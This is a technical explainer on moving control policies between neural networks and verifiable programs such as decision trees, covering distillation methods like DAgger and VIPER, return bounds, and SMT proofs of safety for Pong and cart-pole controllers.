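# Moving policies between verifiable programs and neural networks, and which guarantees survive

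## Policies, programs, networks and what a guarantee is

A policy is a rule that maps each state of a system to an action. Thermostats and drone autopilots both run policies. The two main forms are programs and neural networks. A program expresses the policy symbolically, as a decision tree, rule list, lookup table, formula or ordinary code. A neural network computes it with layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs serve the task. Networks are easier to train and programs are usually easier to check, so researchers have built methods to move policies between the two forms. They train decision trees to imitate networks, train networks to imitate proven controllers, and compile code directly into weights. Training a student policy to reproduce a teacher policy from the teacher's answers is called distillation.

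The student rarely copies the teacher perfectly, so even with a proof that the teacher never crashes the drone, we need a further argument to conclude anything about the student. Which argument works depends on the copying method and on exactly what the first proof covered.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that a requirement can refer to. Fixing a policy removes every choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by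 chance alone. For robots and vehicles, the states are usually continuous (positions, speeds, angles), and equations of motion replace the probability table.

The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is at most 1 and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected return. This is easier with networks because a small change in a weight usually changes the outputs only a little, so training can follow the gradient. In a decision tree, shifting a threshold leaves the action unchanged in most states and switches it abruptly in a few.

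*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports results on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced. A method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, extracted a three-node tree from a trained network, and that tree scored the full 200, so a very small tree was sufficient even though direct training did not find one.

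### How solvers and model checkers prove things

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula over numbers and searches for values that make it true. Unless it runs out of time, it either finds such values or proves that none exist. To check a policy, an engineer writes a formula in which the system starts in an allowed state, each next state follows from the equations of motion and the policy's action, and some state along the way is bad. Any values that satisfy the formula describe a failing run, and if there are none, the policy is safe for as many steps as the formula covers. Proving safety for any number of steps usually requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting states, excludes the bad ones, and cannot be left in a single step. Checking one step from every state in the set is then enough to cover runs of any length.

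The formula has to include the policy itself, and programs take less computation to check than networks. A path through a decision tree is a list of comparisons. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs max(0, z) for its input z. The solver has two cases to consider for each unit, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network verifiers of the time rarely handled more than 300 to 400 neurons.

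A model checker instead takes a finite MDP and a policy, builds the resulting Markov chain and analyses all of it. A typical requirement is that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal. Storm, the model checker that Gross used, computes that probability numerically, whereas a simulation would estimate it from samples. Checking a network is not much harder than checking a tree, because the procedure needs only the policy's action in each reachable state, but the number of states limits which MDPs it can handle.

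### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that names an artefact, a property, an environment model and the starting states it covers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a system model, an environment model and a property as the inputs to a verifier, which answers yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the claim includes the environment to make the assumptions explicit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot control, adds the set of initial states for which the controller must meet its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) applies the same idea to AI safety, where a guarantee holds only with respect to a stated world model.

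A thermostat shows why all four parts matter. Its rule is "if the temperature is below 20 °C, heat; otherwise, switch off". In the environment model, the room gains 0.1 degrees a minute with the heater on and loses 0.1 with it off. The property is that the temperature never falls below 19, and the starting states run from 19 to 21. Below 20, the room warms to less than 20.1, and at 20 or above, it cools to no less than 19.9. The range from 19 to 21 is therefore an inductive invariant, which proves the property.

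Now let a network copy the rule on 99% of the temperatures between 10 and 30. The other 1% is a strip 0.2 degrees wide. Suppose it runs from 19.0 up to 19.2, and that there the network leaves the heater off. A room that starts at 19.1 cools to 19.0 and then to 18.9. At 18.9 the heater comes on, at 19.0 it goes off again, and the room never reaches 20. Changing any part of the claim can change the verdict:

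| Artefact | Property: never below | Environment: loss per minute, heater off | Starting states | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 19 | 0.1 | 19 to 21 | Yes |
| Network | 19 | 0.1 | 19 to 21 | No, it fails from 19.1 |
| Network | 18 | 0.1 | 19 to 21 | Yes |
| Network | 19 | 0.1 | 19.5 to 21 | Yes |
| Network | 19 | 0.9 | 19.5 to 21 | No, it fails from every start |
| Rule | 19 | 1.5 | 19 to 21 | No, it fails from 20 |

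The agreement rate, the share of states on which student and teacher choose the same action, is 99% in every row about the network, but it isn't enough to determine the answer in any of them.

Gross found the same thing with real networks. In one task, a taxi on a small grid must finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. A language model wrote the weights of the policy network directly. One network met the requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model edited the weights to match a dataset of optimal actions, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Results also depended on the environment model. Six networks completed two jobs with certainty, but in a model with three jobs, four of them still succeeded every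 time and the other two never did.

The artefact that a guarantee covers can be easy to misidentify. Proofs about networks usually concern an idealised version that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed version uses rounded floating-point numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats the deployed version as a fundamentally different mathematical object. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) checked decision trees distilled from the networks that steer a team of simulated drones. They state that the verified object is a probabilistic abstraction of the networks. Their results also assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions, so they don't cover a clustered start.

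### Five kinds of property

Return is an average over runs, so a high return can hide a rare disaster. Safety requires that the system never reaches a bad state, or reaches one with at most a stated probability. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified game of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. An SMT solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree lost.

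Stability means that the controlled system settles at its target from every state in a given region. It is separate from safety and needs a different proof. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a Lyapunov function certifies stability by decreasing along every run, while a barrier function certifies safety by marking a boundary that no run crosses. A policy can get a perfect return without being stable. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree and a network both got full scores but neither was stable, because the score only required the pole to stay above a certain height.

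Robustness to small input changes is a property of the policy alone, so checking it doesn't require a model of the environment. A policy is ε-robust at a state if its action stays the same when each coordinate of the state shifts by at most ε. A robust policy can still choose the wrong action.

Readability is whether a person can follow the policy. It has no agreed mathematical definition, and it depends on how the policy is written, whereas the other four properties depend on how the policy behaves. A tree is not automatically readable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, starts from trees already distilled from networks and prunes them step by step to make them easier to interpret.

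### What happens to a property in a transfer

If the student takes the teacher's action in every possible state, the two produce the same runs in any environment, so every proof about the teacher's return, safety, stability or robustness also holds for the student. The student may not be as readable as the teacher, however.

Other properties survive with a loss that can be computed. Suppose a network thermostat follows the rule everywhere except, perhaps, within d degrees of the 20-degree threshold. The rule eventually holds the room between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, and the network eventually holds it between 19.9 − d and 20.1 + d, whatever it does near the threshold. This bound is useful when d = 0.3, but when d = 2 the lower limit is 17.9, which no longer rules out a fall below 19. The calculation requires the network to follow the rule at every temperature more than d degrees from the threshold,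 and an agreement rate does not establish that.

Everything else needs to be re-verified with a new proof on the student. The taxi network at 98.4% is an example. Only another run of the model checker revealed the failure, and after one more edit to the weights, the model checker had to be run again to confirm that the probability was back at 1.

### Hard cases for "verifiable" and "expressive"

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a study of learned scheduling rules, states the common view that a programmatic policy is usually more verifiable than a neural network. A program that a machine can check may still be too large for a person to read. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal had about 1,800 internal nodes each, or 4,200 at a greater depth setting. A model checker finished its analysis for five drones in 52 minutes, but no person would read such a tree, so the proposal for human auditors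 is to extract safety-critical subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes.

The taxi policies were neural networks, yet Storm checked them completely. They had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and their models had at most 16,496 states. Writing a network out as code does not make it easy to check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general software verifiers, including ESBMC and CBMC, on 912 tasks about neural-network code. In the basic configuration, ESBMC settled 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC returned 492 verdicts, and 121 were wrong.

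Some neural network policies can be rewritten exactly as programs. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, give an example with a single hidden ReLU. The hidden unit computes z = max(0, x), the three outputs are 0.001, 0 and z, and the largest output determines the action, with ties going to the lowest-numbered action. Action 3 wins only when z, and therefore x, exceeds 0.001, so the network is equivalent to one line of code: if x > 0.001, take action 3; otherwise take action 1. Their algorithm converts larger ReLU networks with discrete actions to decision trees, and they prove that the tree and network agree on every input.

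Programs can also be translated into networks. For a whole-number input f and a whole-number threshold c, the expression max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c) equals 1 when f ≥ c and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs reproduce an if-then test exactly.

Rewriting made checking up to 21 times faster on one benchmark and twice as fast on another, but checking could still be slow. When Chang and colleagues put every time step of the first benchmark into one formula, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds for anything over 38 steps with the one-neuron network, and over 64 steps with the equivalent three-leaf tree. Even a policy that fits on one line can be hard to verify, because the formula also has to describe the environment.

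The term "expressive" has a similar problem. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that reproduces it exactly, provided the tree may test weighted sums of inputs. Such trees can therefore represent anything these networks can, but their sizes differ. In an earlier exact conversion, *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), the tree grows exponentially with the network. Chang and colleagues bound the size of their tree by a polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues concede that the exact trees may be too complex to understand. The advantage of networks is mostly that they are more compact and easier to train well, which is consistent with direct training's failure to find the three-node tree.

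### From rule extraction to policy extraction

Researchers used distillation before they applied it to policies. In the 1990s they extracted rules from trained networks to explain them; Trepan, an algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, grew a decision tree by querying a network. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and in 2014 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the idea as distillation. Both groups wanted to reduce the computation needed for prediction. By 2015 Andrei Rusu and colleagues had applied distillation to policies, training small networks to copy larger ones that played Atari games. In 2018 two groups used programs as the students instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the work of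 one group, Abhinav Verma and colleagues, who searched for programs that stay close to a trained network and earn a high return. The other group, Bastani and colleagues, copied networks mainly so that the copies could be verified. Later work, which Manganaris and colleagues review, used counterexamples from failed proofs to guide the search for a program, and by 2022 Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu were training programs by gradient methods without a network teacher.

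## Agreement with the teacher and what it implies for return

Most distillation methods train a student to choose the teacher's action as often as possible, and the agreement rate measures how often it does. A high enough agreement rate provably keeps the student's return close to the teacher's. In practice, the rate may need to be 99.99%, and it has to be measured on the right states.

### Why the choice of states matters

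An agreement rate depends on the distribution of states used to measure it. For a student π, a teacher π* and a distribution d, the agreement rate is the probability that π(s) = π*(s) when s is drawn from d. The disagreement rate ε is one minus that probability. In the thermostat example, d was uniform over temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees. Researchers more often compare the two policies on states recorded from the teacher's runs. However, the student may reach other states when it runs, because its own actions affect which states come next.

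A teacher that drives well keeps to the middle of the lane, so recordings of its driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the kerb. A student can match 99.9% of the recorded actions without learning to steer back. One bad action then takes it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors and drifts further away. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this problem, called distribution shift, can make the loss grow with the square of the number of steps.

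A small calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, each step is worth 1 point, and the student has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step. If an error forfeits only that step's point, the average loss is 0.2 points, or 0.4 over 400 steps. If an error also ends the run, the average loss is 18.8 points over 200 steps and 70.5 over 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. The agreement rate on the teacher's states is 99.9% in all four cases.

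### DAgger: training on the student's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record the states it visits and its actions there, and train a first student on these pairs.
2. Run the student and record the states that it visits.
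3. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new student on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

The dataset gradually fills with situations that the student's errors produce, each labelled with the action the teacher would take to recover. Labelling takes a lot of effort when the teacher is a person, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes variants that request labels only in unfamiliar or risky states. In extraction the teacher is a network, so each label requires only one evaluation of that network.

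Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert as the teacher. When they trained only on the expert's laps, adding more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. Students trained on its runs often got stuck right against obstacles, a position missing from their data. DAgger's students met that position in later rounds and learned to get out of it.

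The same thing happens when the student is a program. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extracted rule lists from networks that land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard task. Lists trained only on the teacher's runs crashed the spacecraft at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, even though more detailed lists agreed more closely with the teacher on the states the teacher visited. The most detailed lists trained with DAgger reached a return of 155, compared with the teacher's 221.

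### From disagreement to lost return

To calculate how disagreement with the teacher affects return, we need to know how much each wrong action reduces it. Let V(s) be the student's expected discounted return from state s, and let Q(s, a) be that return if the student first takes action a and then follows its own policy. The advantage of a, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the amount the student would gain by taking a once.

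Now run the teacher from a starting state s₀ and work out the student's advantage for each teacher action. At step t it is, on average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Multiply by γᵗ and add up all the steps. The rewards sum to the teacher's return. The term γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next step, with a minus sign, so everything else cancels except −V(s₀), which is minus the student's return. Writing J for the expected return, this gives

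J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · A(s, π*(s)).

Here d*(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The identity is the performance-difference lemma, which Garrido-Merchán credits to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

The return bound takes two more steps. Where student and teacher agree, the advantage is zero, because the teacher's action is the one the student would take anyway. Where they disagree, it is at most 2·Rmax/(1−γ), where Rmax is the largest size of a single reward, because Q and V both lie between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). The disagreeing states have total weight ε, so

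J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2·Rmax·ε/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how many steps offer a chance to err, and the other is the highest possible price of one error.

With γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100·Rmax and 100·Rmax, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200·Rmax. The bound on the student's loss is 20,000·Rmax·ε, which reaches 200·Rmax at ε = 1%. A 99% agreement rate therefore guarantees nothing about return. For any γ, the bound stops being informative once ε reaches 1−γ. To guarantee that the student loses at most a hundredth of the largest possible gap when γ = 0.99, ε has to be 0.01% or less, which is one state in 10,000.

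Swapping the roles of the two policies gives a second version of the identity, which averages over the student's states and prices each error with the teacher's values:

J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · [V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))],

where d now describes the student's runs. The bracket is the cost of one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest such cost. For a run of T steps with costs between 0 and 1 per step, they show that the student loses at most uTε, with ε measured on the student's own states. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If an error ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the square is back.

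DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of its students loses at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in the student class on all the states collected over N rounds. If no tree of the permitted size fits the teacher on those states, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires a no-regret training method, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex loss, a bowl-shaped error function with a single lowest point.

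Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question how much training on the student's own states adds. They trained students on the teacher's runs alone, with a logarithmic loss that heavily penalises a student for giving the teacher's action a low probability. For a deterministic teacher and a student that uses the same policy at every step, they proved that the lost return grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for DAgger when errors are recoverable. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, the lost return as a share of the total reward did not grow with the length of the run.

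The main theorems of Foster and colleagues assume that the student class contains the teacher. This is plausible when one network copies another of the same design, but a tree of a few hundred nodes rarely reproduces a network exactly. Their result also doesn't reduce the worst-case loss for a student whose disagreement rate is already known. They note that problems with only three states can attain the quadratic loss.

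### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all wrong actions as equally bad. A small tree has few nodes, so it makes sense to use them where mistakes greatly reduce return. Ross and Bagnell had already made this kind of training account for how bad each action's consequences are in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), and Bastani and colleagues built VIPER on a similar idea.

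They start from the cost in the second identity, ℓ(s, π) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)). Averaged over the student's states and multiplied by T, it equals the lost return exactly. It is generally not convex, however, so they replace it with an upper bound: a convex penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, multiplied by the weight

w(s) = V*(s) − minₐ Q*(s, a).

This is the gap between the teacher's value and the value of the worst action. It is large in critical states, where a wrong move can forfeit most of the remaining reward, and close to zero where the choice hardly matters. DAgger with this weighted loss is called Q-DAgger, and VIPER adapts it to decision trees:

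1. Start with an empty dataset and use the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy M times, label every visited state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a training sample from the dataset, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree by repeatedly adding the threshold test that best separates the labels. This tree becomes the current policy.
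5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best in cross-validation.

Some networks output action probabilities but no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as Q*, so a state gets a large weight when the teacher gives some action a very low probability.

Under the Q-DAgger theorem, with probability at least 1−δ, one of the N policies falls short of the teacher's return by at most Tε_N plus a term that grows no faster than logarithmically. ε_N is the smallest average weighted loss that any policy in the class achieves on the collected states. DAgger's bound has an extra factor u. On cart-pole, letting the pole fall loses all later reward, so u is about T and DAgger's bound is quadratic in T, however well the student behaves in critical states. In the Q-DAgger bound, ε_N already weights errors by how much return they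 lose, so the bound is proportional to T when the student is accurate in the critical states.

Decision trees do not have a convex loss, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no training method for trees meets the theorem's no-regret condition. VIPER's tree learner is therefore a heuristic that the theorem does not cover, and the trees it produces have no proved bound on their return. Even where the theorem applies, the number of rounds must grow like w_max²·T²·log(1/δ), where w_max is the largest weight, T is the number of steps in the task, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. For a 200-step task with weights up to 200 and δ = 5%, that is nearly five billion rounds, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, whereas VIPER's run on Pong used 80.

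### When better agreement earns less

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the policy with the higher agreement rate performs worse. With their parameter set to k = 9, the task amounts to a corridor of rooms numbered −9 to 9. A run starts in room 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. The reward in room 9 is slightly less than 30 points, say 29.5. Room −8 has a trapdoor that leads to a reward of 30. The run ends with no reward if the policy tries to go down in any other room or walks off the left end.

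The teacher walks left to room −8 and goes down. It would walk left from almost any other room, because there is enough time to reach the trapdoor. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of its ten decisions but walks past the trapdoor and earns 0, whereas one that always goes right agrees in one of ten and earns 29.5. The exact loss ℓ ranks the two correctly, because the left policy loses 30 points through its single error and the right policy loses 0.5 in total through its nine.

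VIPER's weights would not fix this ranking. They depend on the worst action in each room, and in every room where either policy errs, the worst action loses all 30 points. These rooms all get the same weight, so the left policy still has the lower weighted loss. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by scoring each action by the points it would lose, and changes the tree-growing algorithm to minimise the total. For small trees, it adds a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, because fitting the losses alone took more nodes.

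On Pong, with tree size capped at 80, their method reached a return comparable to VIPER's using only the teacher's runs. VIPER itself scored a perfect 21, but a version restricted to the teacher's runs scored −7.6, although both were equally faithful to the teacher.

Similar reversals occur in ordinary benchmarks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple statistical model that agreed with its teacher 82.9% of the time on the Atari game MsPacman but played poorly. On RoadRunner, a tree with only 54.7% agreement outscored its teacher. On cart-pole, Garrido-Merchán extracted a nine-rule list that agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but earned about 210 points, compared with the network's 490. The list's thresholds were too coarse, and small errors accumulated over the episode.

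### How large the trees are and how well they do

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on Pong by finding the smallest tree from each method that reached a given score.

| Score on Pong (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Among trees with a perfect score, VIPER's is about a tenth of the size of the unweighted one, which makes the proofs in the next section much faster. Bastani and colleagues think the tree is probably smaller because VIPER concentrates on critical states. One reviewer asked exactly why the unweighted trees were larger and how common tasks with critical states are.

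Garrido-Merchán's comparison suggests that the benefit of VIPER's resampling depends on the task. On cart-pole, trees trained with it scored about the same as DAgger trees trained without it, or if anything slightly lower. That test measured return at several tree sizes instead of finding the smallest sufficient size. It also replaced the Q-values, which the teacher did not provide, with the margin between the teacher's two highest-scoring actions.

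On harder tasks, the tree often scores below its teacher. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER matched its teacher on cart-pole but scored 0.55 against the teacher's 0.97 on DoorKey, a grid puzzle with a locked door, and 164 against 283 on LunarLander. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with at most 1,024 leaves scored close to their teachers on most tasks but well below them on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated running robots. The limit on size is a likely reason, since Bastani and colleagues got 4,014 points on HalfCheetah, against the network's 4,189, with a tree of 9,757 nodes, or nearly 4,900 leaves. The pruning study also found a tree that beat its teacher on LunarLander, possibly because the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better.

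### Computing the loss exactly

On a small enough task, we can compute ε exactly instead of estimating it, and calculate the effect of each error instead of assuming the worst. Garrido-Merchán studied a two-room grid world with 16,944 reachable states and γ = 0.99, in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The teachers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the students were programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each program is an ordered list of rules such as "if there is a path to the goal, move along it", and the first rule that applies determines the action.

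The method records the teacher's most probable action in every reachable state, then builds the list one rule at a time, favouring rules that cover many states correctly. Because the transition probabilities are known, solving a system of linear equations gives the exact return of any policy, and solving a second system gives the exact share of time the policy spends in each state. The disagreement rate is then a sum over states, with no sampling error. Garrido-Merchán also ran the programs in a standard Prolog engine and checked that they chose the same actions as the version used in the calculations.

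In 15 runs with fully trained teachers, the disagreement rate was typically 5.0%. The worst-case bound then allows a loss of about 994, five times the largest gap that is possible in this task. Garrido-Merchán therefore went back to the identity and kept the actual advantage at each disagreeing state:

|J(π*) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σ d*(s) · |A(s, π*(s))|, summed over the states where the two disagree.

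This certificate was 0.073, tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. The actual gap was also 0.073, in the student's favour. The two numbers match because the teacher's action was never better than the student's in states where they differed, so all the terms had the same sign and taking absolute values did not change the size of the result.

When Garrido-Merchán cut the teachers' training short, the signs were mixed in 10 of the 15 runs, and the certificate for the extracted programs was typically 0.739, compared with an actual gap of 0.366. The certificate is less useful as a guarantee than the factor of 13,700 suggests, because computing it requires the student's exact values, and anyone who has those can subtract the two returns to get the gap. The worst-case bound uses only ε, which is why it can be so loose. The certificate is mainly useful for showing which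 disagreements matter.

### Editing a program past its teacher

Exact returns also make it possible to improve a program after extraction. Garrido-Merchán's edit loop proposes adding a rule, deleting one or reordering the list. It computes the new return exactly and keeps the edit only if the return rises by at least a fixed margin τ. The return therefore never falls, and since it can't exceed Rmax/(1−γ), the loop accepts at most 2·Rmax/((1−γ)τ) edits. No single proposed edit improves the final program by τ or more, but a better program may still exist.

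The six-rule programs extracted from fully trained teachers already had the optimal return of 0.8122 and needed no edits. Programs extracted from undertrained teachers averaged about 0.60. After at most two edits, 14 of these 15 programs reached the optimum and the other reached 0.8108, although the paper's abstract reports that every run reached the optimum. All 15 beat their teachers, even when the teachers sampled actions from their learned probabilities, which gave the teachers better returns than always taking the most probable action.

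The typical disagreement rate rose from 29.2% to 31.5% as the programs improved, because the accepted edits moved them away from the teachers' mistakes. A method that only maximised agreement would have rejected such edits.

The acceptance test is the same no matter who proposes the edit. Garrido-Merchán showed three of the weaker programs to Claude, a language model. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent that arrived there without the key got stuck. It wrote four edits, all four passed the exact test, and all three programs reached the optimum. The random search had needed 65, 98 and 57 evaluations to reach it. The guarantee covers return in this one grid model. In a separate experiment, similar programs also worked on grid sizes they had not been extracted from.

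### How many rules a faithful copy needs

When the state consists of continuous measurements, there is no finite list of states, so Garrido-Merchán's rules test whether individual measurements lie above or below fixed thresholds. These thresholds divide each measurement's range into B bins. The bins form a grid of cells, and a rule list assigns one action to each cell. It can therefore match the teacher throughout a cell unless the teacher's action changes within it.

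As B grows, the cells that contain such a change take up less space. Garrido-Merchán proves that the disagreement rate of the best possible list falls at least as fast as 1/B if the boundaries between the teacher's actions have finite area and the visited states are spread fairly evenly. The return bound then shrinks at the same rate. The proof concerns the best list at each resolution, which the greedy method that builds the rules may not find.

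Closer agreement with the teacher requires more cells. If the teacher switches actions along a slanted boundary, a grid can only approximate that boundary with a staircase. With B divisions per dimension, the boundary crosses roughly B cells in two dimensions and Bᵈ⁻¹ in d dimensions. Halving the disagreement rate means doubling B, which multiplies the number of boundary cells by 8 for the four measurements of cart-pole and by 128 for the eight of LunarLander. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In numerical tests with a slanted boundary in two, three and four dimensions, the cell counts grew with exponents of 1.00, 2.01 and 2.91, close to the predicted 1, 2 and 3.

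The extracted lists had far fewer rules than these counts, because one rule can cover many cells and the method does not require every cell to be correct. With 12 bins per measurement, B³ is 1,728 for cart-pole, but the lists had about 120 rules and recovered 98% of the teacher's return. For LunarLander, B⁷ is almost 36 million, but the lists had about 300 rules, and their agreement with the teacher levelled off near 78%.

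## Proving properties of the extracted tree

A tree can agree closely with its teacher network and earn the same return, yet still fail from some starting states. If the tree will control the system, only the tree needs to be verified. An engineer can use the network to train the tree, then verify the tree on its own. Bastani and colleagues verified trees this way for safety, stability and robustness.

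### A proof that the paddle never misses

The safety example is a version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom edge. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom edge and misses the paddle. A state consists of five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The actions are left, right and stay.

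The policy should never lose, however long the game lasts, but a solver can only follow the ball for a fixed number of steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore reduce the claim to a single round trip:

1. The upper half of the screen is the safe zone, and every game starts with the ball there.
2. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step. Bounces preserve the speed, so this assumption only restricts how the game starts.
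3. At that speed, the ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the 20-unit screen and come back.
4. If the ball always returns to the safe zone within 40 steps, each return counts as a new start, and the same argument covers the next trip.

The safe zone serves as an inductive invariant, although the ball may leave it for up to 40 steps at a time. The solver checks an even simpler claim, that a ball starting in the safe zone and moving down must be moving up at some point within 40 steps. The ball can change direction this way only by hitting the paddle.

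The claim translates into a formula because the game is piecewise linear. The tree's thresholds divide the states into regions with one action each, and the bounces divide those regions further. Within each region, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one. The formula lists these regions and functions for every step and links the steps. It also includes the opposite of the claim, that the ball never moves up. Bastani and colleagues gave the formula to the SMT solver Z3.

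### A losing start and two repairs

The network scored the maximum of 250 in 50 test games, and the 31-node tree also played perfectly. But Z3 found a losing start near the edge of the screen, in which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Fifty perfect games are weak evidence against a rare failure, since a policy that loses 5.8% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning 50 in a row.

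The network did not lose from this start, so copying the network into a tree introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may lose from other starts, which they had no way to check.

They repaired the system in two ways. For one repair, they examined the failing run, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that assigns a safer action to those states. The other repair lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair they ran Z3 again, and it proved that no losing start remained. Every check took less than five seconds.

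The proof for the longer paddle does not apply to the original game, because lengthening the paddle changes the environment model. The added test changes the tree itself, and it shows a practical advantage of trees. An engineer can change the action in one region and leave the rest of the policy alone, which is difficult to do by adjusting a network's weights.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained a policy to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, and extracted a three-node tree from it. The property to prove was that the pole never tilts beyond a set limit when it starts from any state whose four measurements are all within 0.05 of zero. Z3 proved a weaker version of this property in 1.5 seconds.

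The proof covers only the first ten steps, whereas a test run lasts 200. It also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Bastani and colleagues did not bound the approximation error, so the guarantee holds only for the linear model, not the cart-pole simulator. They suggest finding an invariant set to remove the time limit, and enclosing the true equations between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds to remove the approximation.

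### Stability required a different teacher

To prove stability, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region, and decreasing along every run in that region. If the region contains all states with V ≤ ρ, a run that starts in one of these states can never leave them, because V would have to rise, and the run must settle at the target.

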